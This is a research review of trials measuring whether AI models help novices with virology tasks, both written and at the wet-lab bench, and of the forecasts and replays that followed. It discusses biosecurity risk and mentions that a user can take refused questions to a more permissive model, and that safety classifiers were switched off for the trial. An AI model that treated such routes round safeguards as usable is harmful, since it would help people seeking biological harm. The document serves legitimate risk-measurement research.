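| Group | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 10.4% |
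| Experts with the internet only | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| AI alone | 43.8% (o3), 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 41.1% (average of models) |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, an uplift of 22.6 percentage points. The model o3 scored 43.8 per cent on its own, which leaves 16.1 points of unused capability. The novices therefore gained about 58 per cent of the 38.7 points between an unassisted novice and o3. They would probably have scored higher by copying o3's answers unchanged. Measured against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the unused capability is 9.9 points.

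The choice of comparison matters even more on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Novices with AI scored 0.2 points more than the average model, so compared with that average they made full use of the AI. But the average includes weak models, and a person who knew which model was best could have scored above it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the models too little. In their analysis of participants' notes, 83.1 per cent checked at least some of what a model told them and 51.9 per cent were unsure which of several models to believe. One novice got opposite answers from Claude and Gemini on a virology question and turned to other sources. This is sensible, but someone without training may reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Part of the gap also comes from the choice of model, since participants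 spread their questions over several and sent only a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one they used most.

A person using an AI can score higher than the AI does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, they ended data collection on this set early because a few participants had found some of its questions online, so some of the apparent human contribution may have come from web searches.

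Later models have scored higher on their own. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biological content filter switched off. It scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.7 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, better than every expert who had taken either test. If novices still scored 27.7 per cent on the virology test, their unused capability would now be about 24 points. But novices would probably score higher with better models too, so the AI's score alone is not enough to calculate the current gap.

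The second gap can be measured only on tasks that an AI can finish by itself. A model can answer a biology question, and an agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps) can attempt a hacking exercise, but neither can move liquids between tubes without a person or a robot. Comparing the participants' scores with the score of the AI working alone helps to explain a small uplift. If the AI alone also scores poorly, it is of little use on that task. If it scores well, the participants did not get the help that was available, and people with more practice might get it.

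### What the finding about safeguards covers

The researchers found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. They had a language model read participants' written notes and flag any that described a struggle with refusals, so the figure might include people who met a refusal, rephrased the question, got an answer and did not think it worth mentioning. The percentages published for the treatment arm fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once for different tasks. On that basis, eight of the 77 mentioned difficulty.

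Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards barely hinder this kind of use. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because participants asked for help with exam questions about laboratory problems, not with a weapon. SecureBio excluded openly hazardous material from the Virology Capabilities Test. When the researchers gave the more sensitive Long-Form Virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all requests. SecureBio also found that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, refused to answer more than 90 per cent of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

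A person with several models can take a refused question to another one, which probably partly explains why so few participants complained. The safeguards on any one model then matter less than those on the most permissive model of similar ability. The researchers propose that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because users would not notice them. They did not test this. Such answers would also mislead honest scientists who ask the same questions.

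### A study in which biologists did not know what to ask

The questions in the novice trial stated a clear problem, and most listed possible answers. Esvelt (2025) tested something closer to foresight in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He asked biologists to predict the consequences of releasing mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Esvelt was one of the scientists behind a 299-page report which warned that such organisms could be catastrophic. He ran the study before the report came out, so neither the participants nor the models could have read it.

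Twelve people with graduate training in biology had one hour to complete the task. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two used only the web. Esvelt used copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model being tested, to score the answers out of 100 against the findings of the report. Those with the AI averaged 28.5 and those without it 43.5. A magazine article from 2010, scored in the same way, got 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with only two people in the control arm the study could hardly have detected an effect in either direction. Esvelt describes it as a case study.

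The transcripts are more informative than the averages. The model often told participants that mirror bacteria would be unable to grow, and most of them accepted this and missed the danger. Esvelt then questioned the same model, trying not to give away anything that would earn marks. He asked for examples and explanations, and asked the model to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right. Its summary of that conversation scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 after similar questioning and kept saying that the bacteria could not survive.

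Participants in the novice trial who deferred to the models tended to do better, but Esvelt's biologists did badly because they deferred. The results differed because the model's first answer was right more often in the novice trial.

Esvelt knew which conclusion the conversation should reach, so the 80.2 doesn't measure the AI alone. He acknowledges that even with careful wording, he could avoid dead ends that had taken up the participants' time. He proposes that a model's ability to reveal a new threat develops in stages. At first the model cannot reason about the threat even with expert help, then it can do so for someone who already knows the danger, later for an expert who doesn't, and finally for an unskilled person. If the stages come in that order, a test by informed experts could give warning before less informed users get the same help. But Esvelt has examples of only the first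 two stages, both from a single threat, and he notes that a new model might skip a stage.

### What an answer key leaves out

Like written plans, these tests leave out the practical barriers of getting materials, working with enough skill and persisting through failure. These barriers could cancel much of the uplift measured on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on physical laboratory work and found no significant uplift in completing the core tasks.

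A novice could get around some of these barriers by designing an experiment with AI and paying trained staff or an automated laboratory to run it, a scenario described in *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia. In that case, results from computer-based tasks would be a better guide to the risk than the novice's own skill at the bench. The commentary calls for trials that follow the whole process from design to physical result.

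Tasks with an answer key are also easier than real work, because whoever wrote the question has already identified the problem and made sure it has a solution. In a laboratory, a person may know only that an experiment failed, and must work out which of many steps to ask about. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed veterans of cold war weapons programmes, points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. In the novice trial, participants with AI were more confident than the control arm throughout, but when they reported complete certainty they scored only about 45 per cent on average. They lost one mark for a wrong answer, but a similar mistake in a laboratory could waste weeks before anyone noticed it.

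## Trials in a working laboratory

Participants in the trials described so far wrote plans, answered questions or typed code, and none had to handle living cells. Some researchers think this leaves out what most often stops an untrained person. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, give a reason. Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, but many biological materials occur in nature, and ordinary laboratories own the equipment for working with them. If materials are not the main barrier, hands-on skill may be. The researchers use "real uplift" to mean a gain in what someone can do by hand, as opposed to a gain in knowledge.

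Bench skill is hard to put into words. A beginner following a written procedure may have to wait until the cells look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. An AI might help more than a textbook because it can answer questions as they come up and comment on a photograph, or it might help very little because text can't show a movement or steady a hand. To find out, a few teams have put novices in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, and counted how many succeed.

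### Two small pilots

The Los Alamos team recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. Each person had three days to insert a gene into laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Staff then tested the samples for the protein.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. People who failed could try again, and the totals rose to four and three. Staff confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without it. Chance alone would give the o1 group a two-person lead on the first attempt about one time in four, and with five people per group, only a gap of at least four would have been statistically significant. Experts also gave hints to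 people who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than novices would manage alone.

The team learned more from watching the volunteers than from counting their successes. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Many found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve that problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

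This experience led the researchers to conclude that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather count each person's mistakes and give observers' accounts the same weight as the numbers. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting the size of the treatment arm at one divided by the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1 per cent, the arm needs about 100 people.

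A trial of that size could still miss what the researchers want to see. If AI leads to success in 1 per cent of cases, 100 people have only about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and a single success wouldn't show that the AI caused it. Describing what participants do is a good way to learn how people use a model, and nobody would have discovered the red button from a pass rate. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper limit on the uplift, which only a comparison between arms can provide. The Los Alamos researchers reply that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. That is largely true, although Anthropic had already used a numerical limit as one input when it decided on safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

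Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot was even smaller, with eight people, and found no evidence of uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that everyone, including the people without Claude, did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than many people had claimed, but the hint is weak because the procedures were simple.

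In both pilots, the control arm succeeded too often for the AI to make much difference. The Los Alamos team recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, and suggests making an easy task harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. This works if AI turns an impossible task into a feasible one. If nobody in a control arm of 50 succeeds but 15 of 50 people with AI do, the effect is clear. But if the AI only doubles a very low success rate, a harder task makes the uplift more difficult to detect.

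### How the largest laboratory trial worked

Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders on the design but did not give them authority over it.

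The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, so they were not necessarily new to the subject. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total, for an hourly wage and a bonus on completion. Before randomisation, everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI, without examples from the tasks. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the treatment arm and 76 to the control arm.

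The researchers set five tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and unrelated materials for each task, so nobody worked through a real route to a dangerous organism. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and their only training was in safety. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

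Participants in the treatment arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The models initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the leading models of summer 2025 as a group, and cannot show how much any one of them helped.

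In the control arm, the researchers blocked all AI tools they knew of, including AI summaries in search engines. Only four people in this arm reported using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Both arms could read online forums but could not post, email or message anyone. Critics object that a real attacker could ask strangers for help. If such help can replace an AI, the trial would overstate what AI adds for someone who can get it. One could instead withhold only AI from the control arm and let both arms use every other realistic tool, but participants would then get different amounts of human help, which would add noise.

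The people who judged the results did not know which arm a sample came from. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers with no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both arms. The statisticians also did not know who had used AI.

The team pre-registered the trial but later changed two details. It cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little starting material to reach that target. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one that suits small counts. The team made both changes before learning which arm had done better, so it could not have chosen them to favour a result.

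### What participants achieved

The main pre-registered outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The table gives the success rates for each task, including the preliminary pipetting task and the final measurement task. Most of the rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

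| Task | What participants had to do | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | Measure very small volumes accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Join pieces of DNA in the right order | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Produce a harmless virus in human cells | 18% | 12% |
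| RNA measurement | Measure the amount of a genetic molecule in a sample | 10% | 7% |

The treatment arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. Chance alone would produce a lead that large 5.9 per cent of the time, which is above the 5 per cent threshold. The simplest version of the test the team first planned gives about 4 per cent for the same results, 53 successes against 42, which would have been significant. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

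People with AI also did better on other measures of cell culture. They succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. That comparison excludes people who dropped out, but almost the same number dropped out of each group, which makes serious bias less likely.

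Which arm did better on the core sequence depended on very few people. The published percentages imply that 14 people with AI produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the cloning. Without AI, nine people produced the virus and five of them also completed the cloning. More people with AI therefore got through cell culture and virus production, but cloning kept most of them from finishing the sequence.

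The models' advice was particularly poor on cloning, which required people to work with DNA sequences and choose the right fragments. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

### Why no significant effect does not mean no effect

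The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, and at the lower end it would cut the rate to under 2 per cent. The data fit both possibilities, so the result for the core sequence does not show that AI made no difference.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. Based on pilot simulations, they had predicted that 18.8 per cent of the control arm and 40.4 per cent of the treatment arm would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90 per cent power. Their prediction for cell culture in the control arm was close (53 per cent expected, 55.3 per cent observed), but they greatly overestimated that arm's success at cloning (58.5 per cent expected, 18 per cent observed) and virus production (42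 per cent expected, 12 per cent observed).

The researchers recalculated the trial's statistical power using the observed success rate in the control arm. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, the chance was 73 per cent. Detecting a doubling with 80 per cent power would take more than 300 people per arm, about four times as many as took part.

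The trial can rule out very large effects, such as a tenfold rise in the success rate. But its participants had a fixed number of hours, worked on separate tasks, and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Looking beyond the main outcome

Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, unlike the pre-registered comparisons above. The model treats the tasks as related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the others. It also accounts for differences in ability between participants.

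The model estimates that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated chance of some positive effect is about 85 per cent. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

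The researchers conclude that uplift on an average task is probably modest and unlikely to exceed about 2.6 times. This estimate is more informative than the main result, but it assumes the tasks are similar enough to combine. Cell culture and cloning differ a good deal, and the AI seems to have helped with only one of them. The team tried three alternative statistical models, which gave similar combined estimates but different ones for individual tasks. The 2.6 figure also applies to a single task, while making a weapon requires many steps, and gains at several of them could multiply.

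The results for partial progress were similar. The team had pre-registered an intermediate milestone for each task, and the treatment arm did better on all of them except the one for virus production, where it was slightly behind. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the treatment arm than of the control arm completed each step except the last one in cloning. Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the results for these steps are not independent. The researchers therefore also modelled how far each person got in each task. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

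Taken together, these results most likely mean that AI made novices somewhat better at the early stages, and clearly quicker at cell culture, without making many more of them able to finish. The main outcome is more relevant to a threat model in which only a finished product matters. But someone with more than eight weeks might turn an early lead into success, and the trial was too short to show whether they would.

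### How participants used the models

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day and searched the web less than the control arm did, but both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. That fits the view that people learn bench skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. The comparison is slightly biased against AI, because participants divided their time among several models and may have found them more useful together than any one alone.

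Forty per cent of the treatment arm never uploaded an image, and the researchers suggest that four hours of training may have been too little. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this result does not rule out a benefit from using AI more.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the researchers think the AI group lost confidence because of the models' limits, not because the work was difficult.

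Participants were probably held back by more than poor hand skills. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If wrong information caused much of the problem, better models could produce more uplift in the laboratory even if they did not improve participants' hand skills.

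Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, seem more worrying. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This was a written task, although the institute checked in a laboratory that selected protocols could work. The gap between this result and Active Site's would be expected if novices need more than a good procedure.

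UK AISI has also done its own laboratory research. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This is consistent with the Active Site trial, in which some novices with AI also succeeded at hard tasks. Uplift depends on how many would have succeeded without AI, and the quoted sentence doesn't include that figure. The institute says it aims to publish more of its laboratory results.

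### Whether to test novices or experts

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that it should have tested people with some expertise. A trained biologist already has the manual skill that beginners lack, and may need only a model's text. AI could then make some trained people dangerous well before it makes beginners dangerous, and a developer that tests only beginners would get its warning too late.

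The trial's researchers give some support to the first part of this argument. They think experts may make better use of a model's answers, and point out that other teams have reported AI systems speeding up the work of trained scientists. But nobody has measured uplift in experts doing hands-on laboratory work, and the trials of written plans were inconclusive about which group benefits more.

One argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Experts would then have to be more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed to account for most of the expected successful attacks, which is possible if novices have almost no chance. The calculation assumes that the wish to cause mass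 death is equally rare in both groups. It also leaves out people in between, such as graduates with a few months in a laboratory, who far outnumber people with doctorates and need less help than beginners.

The two arguments are compatible, because novices could pose most of the eventual risk while trials with experts could give earlier warning. A developer needs trials with novices to learn how many people a model makes dangerous, and trials with people who have some training to learn when the danger begins.

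Trials with experts are harder to design than trials with beginners. Beginners are similar enough that random assignment produces comparable groups without much difficulty. One expert may have three years of experience and another twenty, in different specialities, so chance can easily put the stronger people in one arm. A larger trial would reduce this problem, but experts are scarce and expensive.

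One way round this is a crossover design, in which each expert works both with and without AI, as ten of the novices in the computer-based biology trial did. Half of the experts would use AI first. This design needs fewer people, especially when each person's results on the two tasks are closely correlated. For a numerical outcome, such as the time taken, it needs about (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms, where r is that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 means a quarter as many.

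A crossover also needs two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that finishing one doesn't give away the other, and people who use AI first may apply what they learn from it to the second task. Researchers would have to test the tasks on experts first to find a suitable pair. The Active Site team predicted far too high a success rate for cloning and virus production, even after pilot work and advice from specialists, and now recommends larger pilots to estimate the success rate before a trial begins. With experts, the more likely mistake is choosing tasks that nearly everyone completes, as happened with Anthropic's eight participants.

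Active Site has said it intends to reuse its method as models improve, and that future trials could include groups such as PhD students. By autumn 2026, no team appeared to have published a wet-lab trial with experts or a repeat of the novice trial with that year's models.

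## What forecasts, transcripts and newer models say about the laboratory trial

No one has repeated the Active Site trial, so researchers have gone back to its records. Forecasters predicted the result before anyone knew it, and Active Site kept the participants' conversations and notebooks. Researchers can use these to check how surprising the result was, where participants went wrong, and whether newer models would have given them better advice.

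### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, while the trial was running, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey that followed. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what percentage of each arm would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, the rates the trial's designers had assumed, and the result.

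| | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption of the trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated success in both arms, but by much more in the treatment arm, which had AI. The forecast of 12 per cent for the control arm would have meant about nine successes. There were five, a shortfall that chance could plausibly produce. The forecast of 27 per cent for the treatment arm would have meant about 21 successes, and there were four. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the treatment arm's success rate runs from about 1 to 13 per cent, which excludes even the superforecasters' lower forecast of 16 per cent.

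Whether the trial refuted the forecasts also depends on the measure of uplift. The forecasts' overall medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial rules out, since its interval for the risk difference runs from about −9 to +6 points. But they also imply a risk ratio of about 2.3, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Someone who expected AI to double a very low success rate therefore has little reason to change their mind.

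The virologists made the least accurate forecasts despite knowing the work best. They may have found it hard to imagine how a beginner would experience the tasks. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups ranked in the same order more than 75 per cent of the time, which modestly supports the ranking.

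The forecasts also show how little anyone knew about what beginners could do unaided. A METR researcher who helped run the trial considers the control arm's result one of the trial's main benefits, because specialists had disagreed about that baseline. Now that they have a figure, they will find it easier to interpret a gain of, say, 15 points in a later trial.

### How the result changed their view of the risk

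The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The 15 people with the most accurate forecasts about the trial gave a median of 0.18 per cent, and they disagreed about the risk almost as widely as the whole group did.

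Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered the survey again after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues summarise this as most forecasters revising slightly downwards, but by their own count only 40 per cent did. The estimates also moved closer together. Since the forecasters saw the result and the other forecasts at the same time, the survey cannot separate the effects of the two.

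The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25 per cent of the people with AI succeeded and 5 per cent of those without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent. A fivefold uplift therefore only about doubled their estimate of the risk. One probable reason is that the question also covered accidental releases, which can happen without a novice using AI. Forecasters thought success in the trial was more closely connected to the ability to construct a virus than to the risk of an outbreak.

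The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the treatment arm was 7 per cent if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030. These forecasts assume that AI would still give beginners only limited help. Whether that is right depends on why AI helped so little in 2025.

### Where the cloning attempts went wrong

Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, looked for the reason in the trial's records, reconstructing what each participant had done and reading the conversations with the models. They started with a step of the cloning task that people do entirely on a computer, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. Participants had a bank of 17 pieces, and only certain combinations would work.

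The researchers had good reasons to pick this step. Nobody could finish the task after a wrong choice, a model with enough information should have been able to give the right answer, and anyone could check the choice in the participant's laboratory notebook. Advice about an unhealthy dish of cells is much harder to check, because whether it was right depends on what the dish looked like at the time.

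In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them went on to complete the cloning, so most seemed to have failed because they lacked bench skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones, so they recoded each person by the pieces used in the last attempt.

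| Stage of the cloning task | People with AI who reached it | People lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the treatment arm | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out, and 17 never requested materials. Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift, and that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

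They treat 41 per cent as an upper limit because the people with unworkable plans might have made other mistakes at the bench even with workable ones. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able in general, and so more likely to succeed at the practical work.

The count covers only people with AI, so it cannot show whether the models caused the wrong choices. People in the control arm also had to choose, and 18 per cent of them completed the cloning, slightly more than the 16 per cent with AI. Judging by the transcripts, bad advice is a likely cause. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But the cloning result fits two explanations equally well. Wrong advice may have misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly, or it may have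 failed to help people who would have chosen wrongly anyway. In both cases, better advice could raise the success rate.

### Whether bench skill is the main barrier

The opposing view is that advice matters little because laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can pass on in text. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly while someone experienced watches. Instructions have been published for decades, so on this view a model that finds them faster removes the smaller obstacle.

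Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn manual techniques such as measuring small volumes in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure through and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and only learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms. Those students mostly had teachers, however, so the numbers are better evidence for the estimates with supervision than for those without it.

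The trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher. About four in five still passed the pipetting task, and more than half of the control arm managed cell culture, which depends on the kind of skill Olvera describes. AI also seemed to help most with cell culture. It did not visibly help with cloning, which had a difficult step, choosing the DNA, that required no manual skill. If bench skill were the whole barrier, one would expect AI to help more with choosing the DNA than with growing the cells.

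But many participants still failed for lack of bench skill. Of the 29 with a workable cloning plan, 17 failed, and only 18 per cent of the treatment arm produced the virus, even though Active Site had simplified some of the tasks. Olvera cites the sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists but failed to harm anyone with anthrax because its members had no experience of the particular steps. Jia and colleagues could accept that example, since they regard expert judgment as a real barrier. The disagreement is mainly about whether the easiest dangerous route requires such judgment, and a trial with a harmless virus cannot settle that.

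### Asking newer models the same questions

Wrong advice may have been part of the problem, and researchers can test whether newer models still give it. In a replay, they give newer models the questions that participants faced in a finished trial and check the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues report that advice on the cloning step became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces of DNA and the right method, both of which a mid-2025 model had got wrong. They conclude that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that future trials could find greater uplift.

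Newer models also do better on standard tests. By May 2026 the latest scored 55 to 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, according to Hindustan Times. But specialists write the questions in such tests, using technical language and including relevant details that a novice may leave out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists this as one possible reason why high test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. A replay can instead use the situations of real beginners. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poor prompts than the 2026 models do, a difference that an expert's question would not reveal.

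A replay is also much cheaper than a trial. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four leading models while it ran. If a team records the conversations, the requests for materials and the results at each step, others can return to those records whenever a new model appears, without recruiting anyone. Studying the records takes time, though, and METR lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation among the problems that future trials will have to solve.

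The method depends on two assumptions about people. The first is that they would ask a newer model the same things. This is reasonable for the opening question, but each later question responds to the answer before it, so once a newer model answers differently, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. For example, the newer model might ask which materials are available, or the participant might send a photograph. *BenchBench-Cloning (2026)*, which tests how models plan cloning work in reply to a single request, has the same limitation. The paper notes that scientists usually go back and forth with a model, and that the test doesn't measure whether experiments turn out better.

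The second assumption is that people would act on a better answer. Novices in the computer-based trial scored well below what o3 scored on its own, partly because they doubted correct answers. In the laboratory trial, people with AI lost confidence in it over the eight weeks. Users might trust more accurate models more, in which case a replay would understate the improvement. They might also keep doubting good and bad advice alike.

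Even if both assumptions hold, a replay measures the quality of the advice, not how many people succeed. In the cloning task, equally good advice could have led to quite different success rates. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning, or 32 per cent instead of 16. If only half of the 31 people with unworkable plans had followed the advice, and they had succeeded at the bench half as often, the total would have been about 15, or 20 per cent, close to the control arm's 18.

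The effect on the trial's main outcome would be smaller still. Of the 14 people with AI who produced the virus, ten failed only at cloning. If 41 per cent of those ten had succeeded at it, about eight people would have finished the core sequence, or 10 per cent of the AI arm. Even if all ten had succeeded, the rate would have been 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent that the forecasters imagined. This calculation leaves out any time that better cloning advice might have saved for the other tasks, and 2026 models may also give better advice on those tasks.

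### What a new trial would have to find

A trial could test the first part of the prediction cheaply, because choosing the pieces of DNA requires no laboratory. In 2025, 29 of the 77 people with AI (38 per cent) made a workable plan. If the replay is a good guide, a much larger share of novices should do so with 2026 models, and that share should be higher than in a control arm. By the usual sample-size calculation, about 40 people per arm would be enough to detect a difference between 38 and 70 per cent. If the model answers correctly by itself but novices using it still choose wrongly, one of the two assumptions about people has failed.

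METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested a design that suits this question, though on a software task. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Random assignment to models shows what the newer model adds for real users, which a replay can only predict. But the study was a pilot, and it had no group working without AI, so it doesn't estimate uplift over the internet alone. A biology version would need three arms, one with 2025 models, one with 2026 models and one with no AI.

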